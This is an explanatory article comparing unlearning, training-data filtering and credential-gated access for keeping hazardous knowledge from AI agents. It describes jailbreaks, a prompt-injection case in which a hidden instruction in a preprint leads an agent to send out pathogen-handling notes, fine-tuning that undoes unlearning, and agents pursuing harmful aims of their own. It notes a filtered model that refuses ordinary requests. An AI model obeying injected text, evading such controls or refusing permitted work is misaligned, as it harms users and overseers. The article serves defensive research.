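# Withholding hazardous knowledge from AI agents: gated access compared with unlearning

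## Hazardous knowledge and the places an AI agent can hold it

Large language models learn much of their science and engineering from training text, and some of what they learn could help a person do great harm. An AI agent is a language model connected to memory and to tools, such as a search engine, so that it can work through a task in many steps. Withholding hazardous knowledge from an agent means preventing it from supplying or using that knowledge except for people with a good reason to want it. Developers disagree about how to do this, partly because an agent can hold knowledge in several places and partly because some people need the same knowledge for their jobs.

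Suppose a research institute runs three agents on one base model. The public agent answers questions from visitors to the institute's website. The staff agent helps the institute's biologists plan experiments and work out why a protocol failed. The biosecurity agent serves a small vetted team that assesses how dangerous a newly found pathogen might be. A user then asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this question as a typical hard case. A vaccine designer and someone who wants a virus to slip past the immune system both need the answer, and both would ask for it in the same words.

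### What makes knowledge hazardous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to include spoilers. The debate about AI agents concerns a narrower class called hazardous knowledge, which is information or skill that would materially help someone cause mass harm.

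Hazardous knowledge need not be secret. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to guide a well-prepared person. There are also attention hazards, where pointing to a potent method shortens an adversary's search through many possible ones, even if every detail is already in print. So the common reply that "it is all on the internet anyway" doesn't show that sharing the information is harmless.

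According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), language models also let novices find and understand relevant material faster than internet searches alone would, and can supply some tacit knowledge, the practical expertise that people usually build up in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. How much this raises the danger is disputed, because an attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

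Withholding knowledge can draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A user may infer the same about an answer when an agent refuses a question and names the credential required.

Most hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it also has legitimate uses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard examples. The knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons, and knowledge of computer security can be used to protect systems or to attack them. A developer who judges requests by their content alone will therefore refuse some honest users and help some dishonest ones.

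Wybitul sketches how a developer might grade pathogen biology instead. Basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and detail on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification. Each grade corresponds to an access tier, a level of permission that determines which hazardous knowledge an agent or user may reach. The three grades are a poor match for the institute's three agents, because a vaccine designer on the ordinary staff would need the detail on surface proteins, which is in the top grade.

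### Four places

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as four components, $\mathcal{A} = (f_\theta, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T}, \pi)$, where $f_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{M}$ is a persistent memory, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools, and $\pi$ is the policy that governs when the agent answers, consults or updates its memory, or calls a tool. They trace the agent's information to the weights, the memory and the tools. The context, through which the model receives its working material, is a fourth place that can hold information.

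A model stores its built-in knowledge in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) explains that dual-use knowledge shares these numbers with general knowledge, so the same weights support both academic competence and dangerous capability. They contain no separate row or file for virology that an engineer could delete. The institute's three agents run on one set of weights, so unless someone alters the model for one of them, the public agent has learned everything the biosecurity agent learned in training.

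The context is the text that a model receives while it works, including its instructions, retrieved documents and tool results. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) compares it to human working memory, in that the model can use anything in it directly but its capacity is limited. A biologist who pastes an unpublished protocol into the staff agent's context gives that agent the protocol for the length of the session. This doesn't change the weights or give the other two agents access to the protocol.

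Long-term memory persists from one session to the next. It may consist of plain notes, a database, or a searchable index of past conversations. Du gives the example of a debugging assistant that, without memory, relearns the layout of the same code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed it on Friday. As well as storing records, a memory system summarises, merges and reconciles them, which copies a single fact into several places. Lin and colleagues trace one fact from a raw conversation into a summary, then into an index and a user profile. Deleting the original conversation leaves those copies behind.

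Tools let an agent fetch information that its model does not contain. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes how this works. The model writes a message to a program, such as a web browser. The program's response joins the conversation as a new message, and the model then runs again on the updated conversation. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) concerns a consequence of this, that an agent can use a legitimate tool to recover knowledge a developer has removed from the model.

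Material moves between these places. Anything from memory or a tool normally has to enter the context before the model can use it, so the entrance to the context is a natural point for a check. Material also moves from the context into memory. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes "backflow", a loop in which the weights and the retrieved records recontaminate each other after a developer has cleaned only one of them.

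For this reason Lin and colleagues, whose own concern is private facts about individuals, judge an agent by its leakiest route. Their measure of how far someone can recover the target knowledge is

$$\mathrm{Rec}_f(\mathcal{A}) = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[S_f(\tau_{\mathcal{A}}(x; c, \alpha))\big].$$

In this expression, $x$ is a question about the target knowledge, $c$ is the condition under which the agent answers (from the model alone, with memory, or with tools), and $\alpha$ is a permitted strategy for prompting it. The term $\tau_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the full record of the run, including retrievals and tool calls, and $S_f$ scores how much of the target appears in that record. The supremum is the highest average score across all conditions and permitted strategies, so removing the knowledge from the model's weights is not enough if a search still returns the answer. An agent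 passes only if this worst case stays below a set threshold and its usefulness on everything else drops by no more than a second threshold.

### Who asks, who acts and who sets the rules

The user is the person or organisation that makes a request, and the agent acts for the user. The developer sets the rules. In the example, the company that trained the base model and the institute share the developer's role. The institute writes the instructions for its three agents within limits set by the company.

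OpenAI explicitly ranks these parties, putting its own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. The highest-ranking rules, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls hard rules, are mostly prohibitions, and no user or outside developer can override them.

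Ranking instructions does not establish who is giving them. OpenAI acknowledges that when other companies build applications on its models, the model cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. A visitor who types "I am a virologist" into the public agent has not proved it. Wybitul concludes that trustworthy information about users has to come from outside the conversation, through identity checks, institutional affiliations or government certificates.

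Even a perfect identity check covers only the user. The agent may be able to read far more than the person it works for. For example, the staff agent may search a document store that also holds the biosecurity team's files. Deciding whether this biologist may see a file is therefore separate from deciding whether this agent may open it.

### Four threats

A malicious user can reach a hosted model only through an interface the developer controls, and must attack it with words. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have got past filters by presenting their questions as part of genuine scientific work, by choosing obscure chemical weapons, or by replacing the usual words with others. But the developer sees every request and can refuse it, log it or close the account.

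Someone who holds a copy of the weights, whether the developer published them or a thief took them, faces no such interface. The holder can remove every external filter, run the model offline where nobody is watching, and train it further. But the holder does not get the institute's document store or its agents' memories. Those stay on the institute's machines, and a thief would have to steal them separately.

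An attacker may also take control of an agent through text that it reads, which is called prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. For example, the staff agent might open a preprint with a hidden instruction to send its notes on pathogen handling to an outside address. The attacker could then get the notes without logging in to the institute's system, even though the user is honest and has passed every check.

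Finally, the agent itself may pursue harmful aims that neither its user nor its developer gave it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, plans for the possibility that training fails to prevent this, and recommends treating the AI system as an untrusted insider and limiting its access. Vetting users does not protect against this threat, because the agent could pass on what it had read even if every member of the biosecurity team were trustworthy.

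### Three positions

Removal aims to leave hazardous knowledge out of the model's weights. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses the knowledge, while data filtering keeps the relevant documents out of training. Gating keeps the knowledge available and controls which agents or users can access it at runtime, as in Wybitul's scheme of verified credentials. A third approach, proposed by Roland and colleagues and in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, stores the knowledge of each hazardous domain in a removable module, a part of the model that the developer can switch off or delete.

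The table shows what each approach can address in principle, supposing that it works as its designers intend.

| Approach | Places it acts on | Threats it can address | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Weights | All four, where the weights are the only source | Knowledge that arrives through context, memory or tools |
| Gating | Context, memory and tools, plus the model's answers | Malicious user, hijacked agent, agent that acts badly | A holder of the weights, for whatever the weights contain |
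| Removable modules | Weights | The same three as gating while the module is off; a holder of the weights if the developer deleted the module first | Context, memory and tools; any copy that still has the module |

If the developer removes virology from the shared weights, the institute's biosecurity team loses it along with the public and has to get it back from documents or a second model. If the developer leaves it in and relies on gated access, anyone who steals a copy of the weights can bypass the gates and get at everything the model has learned.

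### Control at three levels

A related way to divide the field is by the stage at which a developer intervenes. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, define capability control as setting and enforcing limits on what a model may do, so that nobody can elicit a forbidden capability in ordinary use or under attack. They contrast it with alignment, which aims to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, and attackers exploit this, for example by presenting a harmful request as educational.

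Hazardous knowledge can be controlled at the level of data, learning or the system. Data-level control shapes the training text, for instance by filtering it. Learning-level control changes the model's weights or internal representations, and includes both unlearning and training the model to refuse. System-level control surrounds the deployed model with input and output filters, monitors of its reasoning, and information-flow control, which tracks labelled information through the system and blocks it from places not cleared for it. The first two levels mostly concern knowledge in the weights, while the system level covers knowledge in the context, memory and tools. Removable modules belong to both the learning and system levels, since training creates them and a runtime decision switches them off.

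Siddiqui and colleagues argue that, of the three levels of control, "none is sufficient in isolation". Data-level control works only if the developer finds nearly every document that contributes to a capability. Learning-level control often stops a model from showing a capability without removing it, so further training can bring it back. System-level control can give firm guarantees in some cases if the information is labelled correctly, but anyone who holds the weights can bypass it. The researchers therefore recommend using all three, and consider data-level control the strongest defence for models whose weights are public. The argument that each level is weak alone is persuasive, but the paper does not test combinations, and some difficulties, above all dual-use knowledge, would affect all three levels at once.

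Their definition is also hard to reconcile with the institute's arrangement. They define capability control as setting absolute limits, so detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal is out of bounds in any context, and presumably for the biosecurity agent too. Access tiers are instead based on the idea that the right answer depends on who is asking. The two can coexist if a small core of knowledge is excluded from every tier and tiers govern the rest, but someone then has to decide what belongs in that core. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that it is hard to set absolute limits without damaging the knowledge that benign work requires.

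They answer two objections. The first is that a fully aligned model would need no separate control. They reply that clever reframing can mislead a model's judgement because that judgement is sensitive to context, so a hard backstop is still needed. The second is that removal is futile, because knowledge in a large model is so diffuse and interconnected that nobody can take out the hazardous part without harming general reasoning. They accept that perfect removal is difficult and may not stop an adversary with unlimited resources and unrestricted access to the weights and training data. But they argue that most realistic adversaries are not in that position, and that making the knowledge harder to extract is worthwhile against them.

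## The case for removing the knowledge from the weights

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a user who finds the right wording (a jailbreak) can still get the information. Filters on inputs and outputs have a similar limitation, because the model can still answer any request that gets past them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is inherently safer, because an attacker gains little from jailbreaking a model that no longer has the knowledge.

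Stephen Casper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023) set out an early version of the case. Researchers had recently shown that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten examples could undo its safety training. Casper took this as evidence that such training adds only a thin wrapper around abilities the model acquired in pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of text. Casper proposed "scoping" models, so that a model in a high-stakes setting knows what its job requires and little more. Passive scoping keeps only what the job needs, so the institute's public agent might know the institute's published work and not much else. Active scoping removes a chosen subject, such as advanced virology, and leaves the rest. Passive scoping has the advantage of covering misuses that nobody has thought of, but most later work on hazardous knowledge has used active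 scoping.

From 2024 some proponents also applied the argument to the AI system itself. An agent with harmful aims of its own could not draw on knowledge that its weights lacked. It might rediscover some of that knowledge by reasoning, but current models write out much of their reasoning as text, so a monitor would have a chance to notice. Rathi and Radford (2026) make a similar point about misuse in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They argue that a model with gaps in its knowledge has to reason at length about a hazardous task, which gives monitors more reasoning to examine. Proponents accept that this protection would not hold against a radically superintelligent system, which could work out too much for itself.

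The argument is strongest for models whose weights leave the developer's control. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) points out that nobody can recall the copies of a published model. Refusal training and runtime filters do little against someone who holds a copy. Knowledge missing from the weights is missing from every copy, including a stolen one, although someone with suitable data may be able to train it back in.

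### A proxy for hazardous knowledge

A developer who removes knowledge from a model needs a way to check that it is gone. A public test about real weapons would spread the hazardous information, so Li and colleagues built a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

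The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. One is which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapists need to know this, which is why the question is safe to publish and why removing the answer from a model would make it less useful to them.

Guessing at random gives a score of 25%. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but they do not treat a high score as proof of danger, because making a weapon also requires the reasoning to combine many facts in the right sequence. To check that the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, they used 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive. One model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on both sets, before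 and after unlearning. This supports the choice of topics, though the evidence comes from a single small model.

The benchmark's multiple-choice format is a weaker point. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model can do well above chance without knowing any biology. They discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. Even then, the benchmark tests recall of facts, not whether a model could help a novice work out why a virus culture had failed, which is closer to the practical help that worries biosecurity experts.

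### Unlearning by scrambling activations

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). In a language model, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text while keeping its usual activations for everything else.

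The developer first collects two sets of text: a forget set, which contains hazardous material, and a retain set, which represents ordinary knowledge. Li and colleagues built the biosecurity forget set from the research papers they had used to write the benchmark's questions, and the cybersecurity one from passages on the code-hosting site GitHub. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The developer also keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and chooses one layer, $\ell$, at which to intervene.

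The first part of the training objective, the forget loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\big\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $L_f$ is its length in tokens, and $t$ is one of its tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activations that the model in training produces for $t$ at layer $\ell$. $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector in a random direction that the developer draws once and keeps fixed, and $c$ sets how far along that direction the activations should go. $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is a squared distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over passages. The loss is therefore lowest when every token of hazardous text produces the same activations, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, which carry no information about the text. Li and colleagues found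 that making the activations larger in earlier layers also makes it hard for later layers to process them.

With this loss alone, the model could learn to scramble everything. The retain loss prevents that:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\big\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\rVert_2^2\right].$$

The passage $x_r$ now comes from the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$ and has $L_r$ tokens, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the frozen copy's activations at the same layer. This loss grows as the two models' activations on ordinary text become more different. The full objective is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where the developer uses $\alpha$ to set how much preserving ordinary knowledge counts. Training changes only the weights in layer $\ell$ and the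 two layers before it, which keeps the compute required low.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Li and colleagues measured before and after RMU. MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

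All three models dropped most of the way to chance on the hazardous questions and lost two points or less on MMLU, the general exam. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that reduced biosecurity accuracy the most still left it at 43.8%, and it lowered the MMLU score by about seven points.

A low score might mean only that the model had stopped outputting knowledge still stored in its weights. Li and colleagues therefore trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, using just one prompt from each domain. It broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Because RMU alters only three layers, Li and colleagues acknowledge that it "perhaps obfuscates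 knowledge more than unlearns it". They designed it for a company that keeps its weights private and can apply unlearning just before deploying the model. Rathi and Radford, reviewing later work, report that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

RMU is still a standard point of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) introduces a method that, on two small models, scores lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU.

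### Filtering the training data

Data filtering keeps the model from ever learning the hazardous knowledge, so there is no question of whether that knowledge is gone or only hidden. The developer scores every document in the training data for hazard, removes those above a threshold, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more ordinary science.

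Training data runs to hundreds of millions of documents, so most of the checking has to use little computation. O'Brien and colleagues checked theirs in two stages. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers and used them as a blocklist. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. They then used a small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples, to select which of the remaining documents to exclude. To keep the share of scientific text roughly constant, they replaced the excluded documents with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

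They also tried a stricter version that removed everything the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), scored at chance on the version of WMDP that hides the alternative answers, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. To go further, they rewrote the hazardous papers with false facts and trained the filtered models on those. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

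Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic published a similar experiment that month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of spotting harmful documents, from matching a list of names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy. The prompted model did best on a test set of synthetic documents but was too expensive to run on everything, so they chose a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task. Adding the prompted model as a second check slightly raised the harmful score instead of lowering it. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, which suggests that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it will filter.

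They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. At the threshold they settled on, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction, which looks odd until one subtracts the 25% that a model would get by guessing. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it, so the share of above-chance performance that survived was

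$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67.$$

Filtering lowered the model's score by 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a fall of about 9%, or about a third once the 25 points expected from chance are subtracted. Subtracting chance is right because those points reflect no knowledge, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. The unfiltered model also knew little to begin with, so we can't tell from this experiment what the same filter would do to a model that starts at 75%. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose.

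### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is crude, because a model can learn from a few lines in an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from the occasional French sentence in them. A document filter must either keep such passages or discard the harmless text around them.

Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens, in one of two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context, but training never rewards it for predicting them. In removal, the developer also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal takes out more knowledge but breaks up the surrounding sentences.

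Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They selected the medical features, marked the tokens that strongly activated them, and extended the marks to neighbouring tokens to catch whole phrases like "insert the catheter". They then trained a classifier on these labels that was small enough to run on all the training data.

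Token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their performance dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

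A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one while still answering ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused many ordinary requests as well. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to refuse by telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This does not let it tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not use such a model to apply different rules to different parts of the subject it lacks.

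Labelling errors remain a problem. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped a small share of the labels, filtering became much less effective. A stricter threshold made up for poor labels if the model was large enough, but it lowered performance on everything else. They also warn that very capable models might learn a hazardous skill from the few examples that slip through, in which case filtering would eventually become less effective as models grow, not more. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, have since combined filtering with training steps that suppress a subject during pretraining, which makes the subject harder to train back in.

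It is hard to tell how much filtering developers do in practice. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future training. Developers of biological models have gone further. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of the genome model Evo 2 leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 leaves out many viral proteins. Such data comes as separate sequences, which are presumably easier to sort than prose.

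### One model for everyone

The main drawback of removal is that it treats all users alike, including the institute's biosecurity team. Supporters reply that a developer can maintain more than one version. Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. Rathi and Radford suggest training the missing material back into a filtered model to make a trusted version. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so this should be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues would leave the model filtered and give trusted users access to a database of dual-use documents, since a filtered model can still use information in its context.

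Each of these proposals brings back gating, because the developer again has to decide who counts as trusted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version requires companies to verify customers' identities and intentions. But removal reduces the damage when a check fails, because someone who jailbreaks or steals the public model gets a model without the knowledge. The developer would still need to guard the full model or the database, but far fewer people would have access to it.

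### Knowledge entangled with ordinary science

A harder objection, which Siddiqui and colleagues tried to answer, is that nobody can remove the hazardous knowledge cleanly. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), hazardous and harmless knowledge in dual-use fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither a keyword filter nor a coarse edit to the model can separate them. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) also write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose. Removing those pieces would damage the legitimate work that depends on them.

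RMU's results support this. Overall MMLU scores barely changed, but accuracy fell sharply on the virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material that Li and colleagues had hoped to keep. They attribute the drop to the retain set, Wikitext, which gives the method little indication of which virology to preserve. But RMU did worse with retain sets closer to the subject, because the model began to relearn what it was supposed to lose. The researchers were unsure that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would justify the damage, so they did not attempt it.

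Supporters answer that knowledge can be removed more precisely than RMU removed it. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford removed medicine while only slightly reducing performance in biology. These results show that a filter can spare neighbouring subjects, but they are less informative about what is lost within the filtered subject itself. When O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models kept benign biology, they left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because these overlapped too much with WMDP. The test therefore excluded the area where a vaccine designer would most expect the models to have lost useful knowledge.

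*Mark, Don't Erase* instead keeps the knowledge in the model and attaches a marker to hazardous sentences during training, so that the model learns to treat them differently. Chen and colleagues object to this general approach because the model still learns the material, and a jailbreak might extract it. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, but consider it the safer choice while safeguards added after pretraining remain easy to break.

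How much entanglement matters probably depends on the domain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. By that reasoning, filtering should work well for virus reconstruction protocols but poorly for exploit development, because finding flaws in a program depends largely on understanding ordinary code. Li and colleagues single out cybersecurity as a field where unlearning could hurt defenders as much as attackers.

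## The case for keeping the knowledge and controlling who reaches it

Supporters of gating point out that removing facts that a vaccine designer and an attacker both need denies them to both, and that even a better content filter can't separate the two if they ask in identical words.

Developers face what Wybitul calls the dual-use dilemma over grey-zone requests, which could be harmless or harmful. Refusing them turns away legitimate researchers, but answering them lets an attacker break a plainly harmful project into ordinary-looking questions. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't prevent this, because the model already answers such questions without a jailbreak.

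### From a question to a decision

Wybitul's framework refuses grey-zone requests by default and lets users unlock categories of knowledge by presenting credentials. Before deployment, the developer and domain experts define the categories and choose the credential each requires. Existing lists of dangerous organisms are too coarse for this, so the experts would have to break each entry into parts. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves procurement, cultivation, purification and specialised equipment, and each part has its own mix of harmless and harmful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, because its schedules list precursors as well as finished weapons.

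At runtime, a classifier assigns the model's output to a category, and the system checks whether the user has verified the credential required for that category. If so, the system releases the answer. If not, and the classifier's confidence is high, it refuses and names the verification required. In borderline cases, the system may let the model finish, then log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it.

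Suppose someone asks each of the institute's agents the question about viral surface proteins, for which Wybitul's example scheme requires a biosafety certificate.

| Agent | Person asking | Credential on file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anonymous visitor | None | Refusal that names the certificate |
| Staff | Newly hired biologist | Identity check only | Refusal that names the certificate |
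| Staff | Vaccine designer | Biosafety certificate | Answer |
| Biosecurity | Member of the vetted team | Biosafety certificate | Answer |

The staff agent treats two colleagues differently because the permission belongs to the person. For the same reason, a certified virologist could get the answer from the public agent. If the institute doesn't want that, it has to give each agent its own access tier and release an answer only when both the user and the agent qualify.

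Wybitul argues that access controls are a strict improvement for requests that models already refuse, since honest users gain access and lose nothing. That holds only if very few attackers can get the credential. Verification is a new burden for requests that models now answer. Wybitul estimates its upper limit by imagining a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, and finds that this would affect about 0.85% of queries. An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. But the burden would fall unevenly. Most users would never notice the check, while a virologist in a country without a recognised certificate could lose much of the model's value. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such cases.

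Nobody has tested the proposed framework as a whole, and much depends on how the system recognises restricted content. Wybitul considers gated expert modules, external classifiers and a separate model for each tier. Using separate models is secure but could mean maintaining dozens of them. Other researchers have tried to train the model itself to restrict information according to who is asking.

### Permissions learned by the model

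Large developers give every user the same weights, as *No More, No Less* (2026) observes, so a single model has to behave differently for different people. An early method for this came from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*. They gave authorised users a secret key, a string of ten random tokens that goes into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives ahead of the user's message. They then trained the model on pairs of responses to each restricted question, one a full answer and the other a refusal, using the loss

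$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log f_\theta(y \mid \lambda, x) - \log f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \lambda, x).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\lambda$ is the key, $y_w$ is the response the model should prefer and $y_l$ is the other one. $f_\theta$ gives the probability of a response under the model in training, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ gives it under a frozen copy, so $g(y)$ measures how much training has raised the probability of response $y$. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the copy does. The full answer is $y_w$ when the key is present, and the two responses swap roles when it is absent.

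Liu and colleagues tested the method by locking medical knowledge. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, it answered every question it should have answered, and 99.67% of the detailed answers it gave were ones it should have given. It refused restricted questions under every wrong key they tried, but they tried only ten random keys of each length. The main limitation is that the design has one fixed key and two levels of access, so anyone who learns the key can reach all the locked knowledge.

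The institute would need more than two access levels, because an employee with clearance for computer security should not get virology as well. This case is hard for a model to learn. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write out a permission check before every answer. The model states which permission the question requires and which ones the user holds, then gives a decision. The training examples include users with the right permission, the wrong one, or none.

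The comparison with SudoLM used the WMDP questions, with biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as the permissions. The table shows how often each model gave restricted answers to users who asked without a jailbreak.

| Base model | SudoLM, wrong permission | SudoLM, no permission | Written check, wrong permission | Written check, no permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100.00% | 3.67% | 0.14% | 6.54% |
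| Llama 3 8B | 78.64% | 9.25% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.50% | 17.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

SudoLM mostly kept out users with no permission but let in nearly anyone who held some permission, even the wrong one. SudoLM was designed for a single key, so the comparison is harsh, but it shows how a two-level gate fails when an organisation adds a third level. The written check also resisted several kinds of jailbreak. With this check, authorised users lost little accuracy on WMDP, which had three permission labels. On MMLU, where each of the 57 subjects had its own label, accuracy was 3 to 10 points below that of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

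*Mark, Don't Erase* makes the more ambitious claim that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the hazardous material well. Its method, Token Inoculation, first trains the model on hazardous sentences with a marker attached. It then fine-tunes the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker comes directly before the answer, and to refuse them otherwise. On a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. The average on a selection of MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Plain refusal training cut WMDP biology accuracy further, to 1.9%, but also cut the MMLU average to 47.9%. RMU did slightly worse than Token Inoculation on both measures.

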